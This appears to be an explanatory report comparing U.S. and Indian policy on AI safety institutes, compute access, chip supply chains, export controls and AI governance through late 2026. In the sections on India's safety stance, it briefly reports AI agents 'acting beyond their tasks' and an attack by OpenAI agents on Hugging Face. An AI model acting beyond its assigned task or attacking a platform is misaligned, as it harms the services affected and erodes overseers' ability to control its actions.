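# U.S. and Indian cooperation on AI safety institutes, computing power and chip supply chains

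## The institutions and the technology involved

In January 2023, the U.S. and Indian national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a formal programme of cooperation on advanced technology. A successor, TRUST, followed in February 2025, and a year later India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, a set of essays from the research institute Carnegie India, judged that iCET had achieved more in semiconductors, defence and space than in AI. AI has since become central to the cooperation, which now involves officials who test software, those who license exports and those who subsidise factories.

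### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and develops ways to measure them. Britain created the first in 2023, originally as a taskforce, and the United States announced its own that November, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. India followed in January 2025, when it announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other bodies that the IT ministry coordinates.

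IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the early institutes as having technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks related to, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons and record what it can do. The institutes also conduct research, contribute to technical standards and compare methods with institutes abroad. Without regulatory powers, an institute can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot stop the release if the results are bad.

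The U.S. AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because, according to the Department of Commerce, President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties beyond testing, including representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Indian officials who work with CAISSI on tests are therefore dealing with an office that is also instructed to oppose such regulation by foreign governments, including India's.

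### Chips, data centres and models

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. By August 2026, 237 Indian projects had received 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised compute, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), an Indian government factsheet. About 1,060 GPUs running day and night for a year would supply that much. In *Advancing the India-U.S. Partnership on AI*, Mohanty and Singh (2024) called access to compute a critical geopolitical issue because a few Western countries held so much of it.

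One country can supply another with chips, access to a data centre, or a model, and it can withhold each in a different way. Because chips are physical goods, the supplier can stop future shipments but cannot easily take back chips it has already delivered. A GPU that has reached Mumbai keeps working until it wears out or its software is no longer supported.

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling they need. The host country's courts and police have authority over it, but the company that runs it may be foreign and also have to obey its home government. A customer who rents GPUs from such a company loses access to them if the company closes the account.

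An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that are set during training. Developers keep most frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, on servers they control, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can end that service within minutes, for one user or a whole country, and a government with authority over the developer may be able to order it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone who has downloaded it can run it without permission. Nobody can recall the file after that, so only the next version can be withheld. Many Indian developers build on open-weight models. At a U.S.-Indian meeting that Carnegie India held in April 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues heard a strong view that export controls should not apply to open-weight models.

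In practical terms, "sovereign AI" means AI capacity that a country can keep running without another government's permission. An open-weight model on GPUs already installed in an Indian-owned data centre comes fairly close, even if every part of it came from abroad, while a subscription to an American frontier model does not, however good the model is.

### The chip supply chain

According to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, making a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, and no country can perform all of them for every type of chip a modern economy needs. Unless another source is named, the shares below come from a staff memorandum for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026). Many date from 2021 or 2022, so they are better evidence of who leads than of the exact size of the lead.

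**Minerals and materials.** Chipmakers need silicon, chemicals and rare earth elements. China produces over 41 percent of the world's chip materials, more than any other country, and dominates the processing of the minerals used in them. The United States produces little of most materials, but it and its allies are strong in refined inputs such as wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are made. India is at an early stage. Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its chip programme, includes incentives for making specialised chemicals and gases, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Semicon 2.0 to target 7nm-3nm chip technologies and train 100,000 design engineers*.

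In the design stage, engineers decide what a chip must do, lay out its circuits in specialised software and check the result before manufacturing begins. Design needs little physical capital but accounts for about half of the value added in the chip supply chain, according to the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines*. It is a major American strength. In 2022 U.S. firms took 46 percent of world revenue in chip design and 72 percent in design software and licensing, and Nvidia and AMD, both American, are leading designers of GPUs. India's strength is its workforce, which includes nearly 20 percent of the world's chip designers, a minister told parliament, as Tech Observer reported. However, many of these engineers work on designs that foreign companies own.

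**Fabrication equipment.** Chip factories depend on machines that deposit, pattern and etch layers of material at a scale of billionths of a metre. The United States has over 40 percent of the world market for this equipment, and together with Japan it supplies over 70 percent of the equipment for processing wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates photolithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. India has little to offer yet, and it made equipment and materials priorities only with Semicon 2.0.

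Factories called fabs make chips by coating a wafer with light-sensitive material, projecting a circuit pattern onto it and etching the pattern in. A thousand or more further steps can follow. The industry labels generations of chips in nanometres, with lower numbers for more advanced chips. Cars and toasters can use old generations such as 65 nanometres, while advanced AI needs the newest, around 5 nanometres or below.

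America's share of world fabrication capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) gives 12 percent for 2023. The country is trying to recover, and companies have announced more than $770 billion of private investment since 2020, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), written for the American industry's own association. However, a fab takes some years to start working after it is announced. India is weak in chip fabrication. It had no commercial chip plant in 2021. By September 2026 the government had approved 12, with five in production, according to *India goes for big push towards self-reliance in semiconductors* (2026), by the news agency IANS, but most of the 12 do not fabricate chips. *India approves 12 chip manufacturing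 projects with Rs 1.64 lakh crore investment* (IANS, 2026) lists one silicon fab, two fabs for compound semiconductors (which combine several elements) and nine packaging plants.

**Packaging and testing.** Workers and machines cut the finished wafer into single chips, enclose each one in a protective case with electrical connections, and test it. The United States had only 5 percent of world capacity in 2021, compared with 38 percent for China and 19 percent for Taiwan, and virtually all chips made in America go to Taiwan for this step. This is the stage where India has advanced furthest. Its first three plants to begin commercial production, which belong to Micron, Kaynes and CG Power, all package and test chips. They started between February and July 2026, according to dates in Outlook Business' *Vaishnaw traces India's path from chip imports to fab manufacturing*. Packaging is also an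 easier stage to enter. It adds only about 5 percent of the chain's value, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. Most of India's factories are therefore at one of the least valuable stages of the chain, although its engineers work at the most valuable one.

Manufacturers build AI servers by mounting packaged chips on boards and stacking the boards in racks. LaRocca writes that a single AI server rack holds more than 4,500 chips, which make up over 95 percent of its value. The United States is in a strong position because its companies design and sell the most expensive of these chips, while India is in a weak one because it has to import them. A country that assembles racks from imported chips adds less than 5 percent of a rack's value.

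Data centre operators connect server racks to power, cooling and fast networks. U.S. cloud companies are among the world's largest operators and already have a significant presence in India. India's own capacity is small but growing quickly, from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,575 in 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Electricity is its weak point. Chaudhuri and colleagues list poor distribution, too little variety in power sources and caps on the use of green energy among the obstacles for American firms.

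### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before a good, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The American rules for commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the few facts that determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

To find out whether it needs an American export licence, an exporter checks the item, the destination, the user and the use. It first finds the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, which sorts products largely by technical characteristics. A country chart then shows whether that classification needs a licence for the destination, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. Some people and companies may not receive American exports at all, and others may receive them only under licence,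 even when the item would normally need none, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) explains. Uses such as weapons proliferation and military intelligence can also rule out a sale or make it subject to a licence, and the bureau's rules extend to people who only finance such a project or ship its freight. If a licence is required, the exporter applies and the bureau approves the application, attaches conditions or refuses it.

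Most American exports need no licence, but the International Trade Administration, which helps American firms sell abroad, warns them to check whether they need one even when they are sending a small amount to a friendly country or e-mailing software.

U.S. export regulations cover re-export and transfer within a country as well as the first sale, so an American GPU in an Indian data centre remains subject to American law if its owner wants to sell or transfer it. The regulations also treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This affects the chip industry, which employs many Indian engineers.

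The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and capped imports of computing power for the second tier, which included India. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that a U.S. chip executive put India's cap at 50,000 GPUs, but at only about 17,000 of the next generation, because the cap was based on processing power and newer chips have more of it. Many in India had understood iCET as a promise of better access. The Trump administration announced the framework's repeal in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

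### Who decides what

| Office | What it decides |
|---|---|
| U.S. State Department | Diplomatic agreements on technology, including Pax Silica |
| U.S. Commerce Department | Promotion of American technology exports; oversight of the two bodies below |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (in Commerce) | Which exports need a licence, and who gets one |
| NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (in Commerce) | Measurement methods and voluntary standards; it houses CAISSI |
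| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | The president's science and AI policy |
| India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) | AI policy, chip subsidies and the coordination of the IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| IndiaAI Mission (under MeitY) | Who gets subsidised compute, and which Indian models receive support |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs | Diplomatic agreements on technology |
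| India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry | Trade negotiations and India's own export licences |

The Commerce Department is the most important institution on the American side. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* places it at the centre of AI trade, standards and export promotion, and its secretary oversees both the officials who test models and those who license chips. The White House has lately taken a larger part in testing. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the director of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISSI jointly. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two unnamed former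 officials described a similar informal arrangement in November. CAISSI is still formally part of Commerce, but with the White House involved, a foreign partner cannot be sure whose agreement it needs.

India's MeitY covers more of this work than any single American department. It runs AI policy and the IndiaAI Mission, and one of its additional secretaries, Amitesh Kumar Sinha, is also chief executive of the India Semiconductor Mission, which subsidises chip plants, according to IANS's *India's chip industry push moves from policy to execution under Semicon 2.0* (2026). MeitY can discuss tests with CAISI, but it has to deal with a different part of the Commerce Department for chip licences and with the State Department for Pax Silica.

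Under iCET, the two national security advisers coordinated this work, with support from the State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs. In 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues saw no public sign that this arrangement would continue under TRUST. They thought a proposal to hand the work to the advisers' deputies was a mistake, because fragmented bureaucracies on both sides would need a signal that the leaders themselves backed it.

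### Four questions

The comparison between the two countries turns on four questions:

- **Testing.** Can the two safety institutes do useful work together when neither can hold back a model, and when the American one also has the job of resisting foreign regulation?
- **Rules.** Both governments say they want light regulation of AI. Are their rules close enough for a company to satisfy both without much extra work? Mohanty and Singh expected some divergence as early as 2024.
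- **Access to compute and models.** How much of the AI that India uses could Washington, or an American company, cut off, and how much would keep running?
- **Supply chains.** Can India move from packaging into the more valuable stages of chipmaking, and would that make either country less dependent on China?

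## The American government's case: partners should build on American technology

The Trump administration wants India to build its AI on American chips, models and software, and argues that doing so will make India more independent. The policy comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. International partnerships are the plan's third pillar, after innovation and infrastructure. Executive Order 14320, issued the same month, directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. Two weeks after the plan's release, Kratsios (2025) told Asia-Pacific ministers in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* that the United States meant "to be the global partner of choice".

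In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". If he is right, Washington needs large customers such as India, which gives India some bargaining power.

### Three races

Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State who launched Pax Silica, explained the strategy most fully at a Washington think tank in January 2026. He said that the United States has to win three races: to invent the best technology, to make American systems the world's default, and to secure the supply chains that both depend on (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026).

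The race to invent depends on engineers, and American chip companies already employ many in India. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company's Indian teams work with American ones on the world's most advanced memory designs, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* (2026). This arrangement suits Washington because the designs belong to an American company.

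To explain the race for market share, Helberg compared AI to an app store, which people choose because it has the most apps. "We want everyone on the American stack," he said, where the "stack" is everything needed to run AI, from chips to applications. India would bring users, as well as developers whose products would make American models more useful to everyone else. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said leading American AI platforms have a billion users, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Helberg acknowledged that the more widely America sells its technology, the more easily rivals can get it. He therefore wants partners to adopt strict safeguards, an approach he called "trust but verify".

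China matters most in the supply chain race. Helberg argued that America's opponents were using supply chains for coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". India offers another place to make chips and process minerals. Helberg named both activities in IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) and said India could become "a comprehensive partner". The best evidence for chipmaking so far is Micron's $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat, which Mehrotra expects to assemble and test hundreds of millions of chips and complement Micron's American factories. India's role in mineral processing is still more of a hope. Helberg estimated in January, before India joined, that the Pax Silica countries already had about 76 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, so India's value to the coalition is mostly in what it might build later.

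In *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, an opinion column written from the summit, Ratna reports that American officials valued India because it could fill several of these roles at once, while most emerging economies supply only minerals, cheap assembly or customers.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is Washington's main tool for winning market share. The International Trade Administration (2025) asked for public comment in October 2025, and Kimmitt said in New Delhi that it had received hundreds of submissions. The agency then accepted proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, under the rules in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

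A consortium of companies must offer a "full-stack" package with something from each of five layers. The rules on nationality differ by layer and refer to "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | What it contains | Main rule on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Normally at least 51 percent American content by value |
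| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | At least 51 percent American ownership, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Applications | Software for uses such as health, education or farming | No suppliers from countries of concern |

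The consortium does not need a buyer yet. Its lead company, the "anchor member", must be American, have no foreign parent, and have experience selling abroad. Commerce also rejects any package that includes an open-weight model from a country of concern, so an Indian customer who wanted a Chinese model would have to get it separately.

Officials check that an application is complete, which should take no more than 14 business days. Commerce then consults the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office, and aims to decide within 60 days whether the package serves the American national interest. It uses no fixed scoring formula.

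If Commerce approves the package, American officials add it to a "menu" that they show to foreign buyers. The companies may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of their export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. However, approval does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. An Indian buyer could choose a package and the Bureau of Industry and Security could still refuse a licence for the chips in it.

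The rules on foreign companies matter most to Indian developers. In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. An Indian company could therefore supply the model for a package sold in India, but a package for Kenya would normally need an American-owned model. Under the exception for open-weight models, an Indian model could also qualify elsewhere if a majority-American company deployed and supported it. Even so, the programme helps Indian developers more at home than abroad, where they would compete with American companies.

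Companies submitted 78 applications. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), and officials warned that they were short-staffed. Under its own timetable, the department should have answered complete applications by late September. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16, after renaming the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 anchor companies among them, including Microsoft and IBM.

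On November 30, a second route opened that lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). This probably suits India better, since an Indian company with its own model and applications may want only the chips.

### What Washington has offered India

In New Delhi, Kratsios announced that the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and other lenders would start AI programmes for developing countries, and that a new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help governments use AI in public services. He also announced the National Champions Initiative and an effort to write standards for AI agents. All of this was open to other countries too. Indian buyers have since been able to choose among the 33 packages, although Prokerala names none designed for India. Helberg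 planned to return on December 5 for three days of talks on chips, AI and minerals, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026).

Qatar has a more definite arrangement, a government-level agreement signed in November 2026 that allows the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

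It is also unclear how much the programme adds to what companies would do anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue regardless. Their concern applies to India, where OpenAI and AMD announced partnerships with the Tata Group during the February summit, as Ratna reports, more than a month before Commerce began accepting proposals. The programme will matter in India if it leads to sales that would otherwise have failed for lack of finance or a timely licence, but it is too early to tell whether it has.

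### The argument against international regulation

"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi. He argued that countries have different needs, so their rules should be local, and that policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose benefits he thinks the world lost for decades because of fear. He also warned that centralised control in the name of safety could itself become tyrannical.

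Kratsios accepted some rules for AI but preferred ones written for particular sectors and uses. He said that the public would trust AI only if governments protected the public interest. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the United States also endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with 91 countries and international organisations, after declining to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier.

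The point about established companies is probably the most persuasive for India, because a young Indian company often cannot afford lawyers and audits in dozens of countries the way a large American developer can. The case for purely local rules is weaker when the harm crosses borders. If someone uses an American model to attack an Indian bank, Indian law may have had no influence on how the developer tested the model. Kratsios did not explain how a country should protect itself against such attacks.

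The U.S. government is also less committed to local rules than the speech suggests, since CAISI has been told to resist foreign regulation, which could include India's. Kratsios told the summit that America did not want to impose global standards, but two months later Kimmitt said in an International Trade Administration press release that he hoped to see the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

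### Is reliance on America a dependency?

When India joined Pax Silica, Helberg said that "we say no to weaponized dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Kratsios argued that no country can make every part of AI itself, and that a country that waits until it has tried and failed will fall behind. On this view, real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available. American companies would build the infrastructure and hand it over: "They build it; it's yours." Brendan Remington, a Commerce official, added that buyers mean different things by sovereignty. Some want their own language model, while others only want to know where their data goes, and the programme would let each choose.

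This argument assumes that relying on American suppliers does not make a country dependent, and a lot of evidence contradicts that. Kratsios cited the repeal of the Biden-era cap on India's chip imports as a reason to trust the current American government. But India's access changed with an American election, so the repeal is also a reason to worry about the next government.

Singapore had a similar experience in November 2026. On November 15 it signed a declaration on secure technology supply chains with India, the United States and seven other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). Four days later the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, on the grounds that chips sent there were more likely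 to be diverted to unauthorised users. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, so a Singaporean data centre company may need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. Kratsios had promised in New Delhi that partners would be able to own their infrastructure, and the rule makes that harder.

India is not one of the five countries, but the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. The suspension of American models in June 2026 raised the same worry about software.

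When a journalist at Hudson Institute asked about winning over allies, Helberg described President Trump's tariffs as "probably our biggest source of leverage". S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's MeitY, sat on a panel with Helberg in New Delhi and warned against becoming "tied down to just one dependence", without naming a country.

Washington can reasonably reply that India cannot make advanced GPUs, so its real alternatives are to rely on another supplier or go without. The November rule targets companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, so a partner that keeps chips away from them has less to fear. India would also keep its installed chips and downloaded open-weight models, whatever Washington did later.

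That reply does not cover the next generation of chips or access to American frontier models. India can get both only while Washington allows it, so India would depend on the United States. Washington can still argue that this is safer than depending on China and cheaper than falling behind, but the strength of that argument depends on how it has treated its partners. The new licence rule came less than a year after Singapore became a founding member of Pax Silica.

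## The Indian government's case: use foreign technology and keep control

Indian officials accept much of Washington's argument. They agree that India cannot make every part of AI on its own, and they want American chips, data centres and models. But they also want India to be able to reject any one supplier, and to keep its most important systems running if a supplier refuses to supply it.

The Economic Survey 2025-26, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy, gives the fullest official account of this position in its chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*. The chapter is advice rather than policy, but ministers and MeitY officials make most of the same points.

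### Strategic autonomy and sovereign AI

Strategic autonomy is India's policy of making its own decisions without a binding alignment with any great power. It still allows India to join coalitions such as Pax Silica and to import technology. The finance ministry's economists call complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient". They recommend staying open where that makes India more capable, while protecting critical functions from shocks abroad. MeitY's Krishnan said a market as large as India's needs "some degree of strategic autonomy", according to Biometric Update's *India pushes for strategic autonomy in biometrics, DPI and AI*. India already applies this to telecoms and CCTV cameras, and he noted that the United States and Europe want more autonomy too.

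Officials define "sovereign AI" in different ways. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, defined it as control over the design, deployment and governance of AI systems, and said it did not require isolation, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Additional Secretary Abhishek Singh says sovereign AI does not mean working* (2026). Krishnan set a stricter standard in NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*, saying India should avoid a situation in which "somebody else holds the kill switch".

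An American cloud service that Indian officials configure and supervise might pass Singh's test, but it fails Krishnan's because the company could still close the account. In December 2026, Prokerala's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* reported that experts at a New Delhi roundtable were still debating whether such a service could count as sovereign.

### Applications before the largest models

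Officials assume that India will gain more from using AI widely than from building the largest models. The economists' reasoning is mostly about cost. A few foreign companies have the money, chips and experienced staff to build frontier models, and export controls make the best chips harder to get. Large data centres would also compete with Indian households and factories for electricity and water. A small model built for one task can run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so a start-up or a town council can afford it. The economists also see an advantage in starting late, since India can avoid the debts and energy bills the leading companies have taken on.

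IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw also expects the financial returns to come from applications. In edited summit remarks published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026), he said that smaller, focused models could handle more than 90 percent of uses. At Davos in January, he predicted that large language models would "become a commodity", as Business Today (2026) reported.

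The economists describe existing examples, such as thermal imaging that screens for breast cancer where specialists are scarce, and farm networks that have helped 1.8 million farmers in 12 states with prices and logistics. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) cites productivity gains of up to 30 to 50 percent from AI farming advice in states such as Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra. These gains are the best results from selected projects, so an average farmer should expect smaller ones.

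Vaishnaw's 90 percent figure is a belief rather than a measurement, and it doesn't account for how valuable each use is. The other 10 percent could include cyber defence and scientific research, where having the most capable model matters most. His prediction that models will become a commodity is also uncertain. If several companies sell similar models, India can wait and buy cheaply, but waiting will put it at a serious disadvantage if the best models become much more capable than the rest and their developers restrict access.

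MeitY has already moved away from an applications-only policy. Krishnan told NDTV that many people had advised India to use open-source models and build none of its own. He called this "fairly sound advice", but said that consultations had persuaded the ministry that India needed its own models in some areas. Besides the kill switch, his reason was that foreign models are not trained enough on Indian languages and culture. The government therefore funds Indian models, preferably small ones. Krishnan has since extended the argument to robotics, where he wants India to develop its own products rather than only support other countries' inventions, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

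The economists do not want companies to adopt AI as fast as possible, because AI could replace work that Indian IT firms do for foreign clients. They propose an AI Economic Council that would sort uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", partly according to how well workers could adjust. The American case has no equivalent, and Kratsios warned the same countries mainly about the harm delay could do.

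### Cheap compute for Indian users

The second premise is that the state should make compute affordable. In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), Krishnan said officials first considered paying part of the cost of building capacity, but thought this would limit how much companies built, so they chose to subsidise users instead. Private operators offer GPUs at an agreed price, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups, researchers and students. This gives operators customers and a reason to keep building if demand grows.

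Users pay less than 100 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 elsewhere, according to the Press Information Bureau. In Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*, Krishnan puts the Indian price at about a quarter of the global cost, so the size of the saving depends on which foreign price is used. Start-ups building Indian models can also have up to 25 percent of their compute costs covered by a mix of grants and equity.

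Vaishnaw calls compute a "public good" and contrasts India with countries where a few companies control it. The phrase is a little misleading, because two projects cannot use the same GPU at the same time. Officials have to choose who gets the subsidised hours, which gives the IndiaAI Mission considerable influence over which Indian companies succeed.

### Foreign investment, with conditions

India wants foreign companies to build much of its infrastructure. The Press Information Bureau lists planned investments of 2.9 trillion rupees by Amazon, 1.5 trillion by Microsoft and 1.25 trillion by Google. Krishnan says the 2026 budget clarified how India taxes foreign companies that serve world markets from Indian data centres.

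The government has so far avoided a general requirement to keep data in India. The finance ministry's economists want to preserve that openness but add conditions for companies that process Indian personal data on a large scale:

- The company could process the data abroad, but it would have to keep an up-to-date copy in India, along with material derived from it.
- Indian regulators could trace how the company had used the data, and order it to delete data, retrain a model or suspend a use.
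- A company that earned a lot from Indian data would have to contribute to Indian AI. It could choose how, for example by funding research, sharing compute or training models for local needs.

Start-ups and developers of Indian models would face lighter duties. The government would offer access to public datasets and contracts to encourage compliance. None of this is law yet. If India adopts it, American companies will probably object to the copies and the contributions. CAISI has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

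Officials want much tighter control over critical systems. India is building a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses. In November 2026, officials said the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of the leading models, but did not name a benchmark. Even on that estimate, a department that switched would lose some capability to gain control. That may be worthwhile for translating documents, but it is riskier for defending a network against an attacker who uses a better model.

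### The AI Impact Summit

Indian officials also argue that a few leading countries should not write the rules for everyone else. They made this case at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held from February 16 to 21, 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The summit followed others at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and was the first in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

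Two months earlier, Krishnan had told CSIS that India wanted a leaders' declaration, wider access to AI resources, and attention to applications that developing countries could use. He said the organisers had tried to move away from the earlier emphasis on safety.

India got its declaration, and an unusually broad group endorsed it. By February 21, 88 countries and international organisations had signed on, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*. The list published with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

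The declaration covers seven themes, and each has at least one voluntary initiative.

| Theme | Main initiative |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A charter on spreading basic AI resources and supporting local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
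| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

The signatories only "take note of" most of these initiatives. No country promised chips, money or access to its models. India therefore won broad agreement that access to AI matters, but the countries that control the technology took on no new obligation to share it. The section on security endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits Washington. The lack of obligations probably helps explain why the United States endorsed this declaration after rejecting the one in Paris.

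The summit also brought promises of investment. Vaishnaw put infrastructure commitments at more than $250 billion, according to NewsX, while in his edited remarks he referred to an investment "opportunity" of over $200 billion in two years. Neither figure is money already spent, and the larger one may include some older promises, since the Amazon, Microsoft and Google plans were public before the summit began.

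### No pause, but a seat at the table

In September 2026, researchers at leading AI companies warned publicly about catastrophic risks, and calls for a pause grew. In Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), IT ministry sources said India had no reason to slow down because the danger came from frontier models and "we are not at the frontier end of it." They also said that companies already had to report cyber incidents, including AI agents acting beyond their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the rules on the deadlines and content of those reports.

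Vaishnaw had sounded more worried a few days earlier. He said AI's risks to users made regulation necessary, and that keeping AI safe was much harder to imagine than keeping nuclear technology safe. Kratsios had used the nuclear comparison in New Delhi to warn against too much fear.

The ministry's reasoning makes sense for Indian research, since pausing work on a crop adviser would do little to reduce frontier risks. But it does not address the risks to Indians who use foreign frontier models or are targeted by people using them. India was already ChatGPT's second-largest market in late 2025, according to the CSIS interviewer, Gregory Allen.

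That exposure is a good reason for India to want a say in safety rules. In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety and incidents, and to hold further talks in November. On October 7, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said India and other countries had to be part of the consultations that produce regulations. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI needs guardrails.

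India would have more influence in those talks if it brought technical work as well as a large market. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed out in the same article that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. Indian officials also moved their own summit away from safety, so they may find it harder to insist on a place in safety talks eight months later.

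### Can India keep control while it imports the chips?

The finance ministry's economists tested part of the strategy by simulating Indian data centre operators over ten years. Each operator needed finance, electricity and GPUs before it could expand. In the main scenario, demand for data centres grew by 24 percent a year and India accounted for 4 percent of world GPU demand. Lack of finance held operators back at first, but waiting for GPUs soon became the main obstacle and remained so for most of the period. When the economists made finance easier to get and raised Indian demand, operators reached the GPU shortage sooner.

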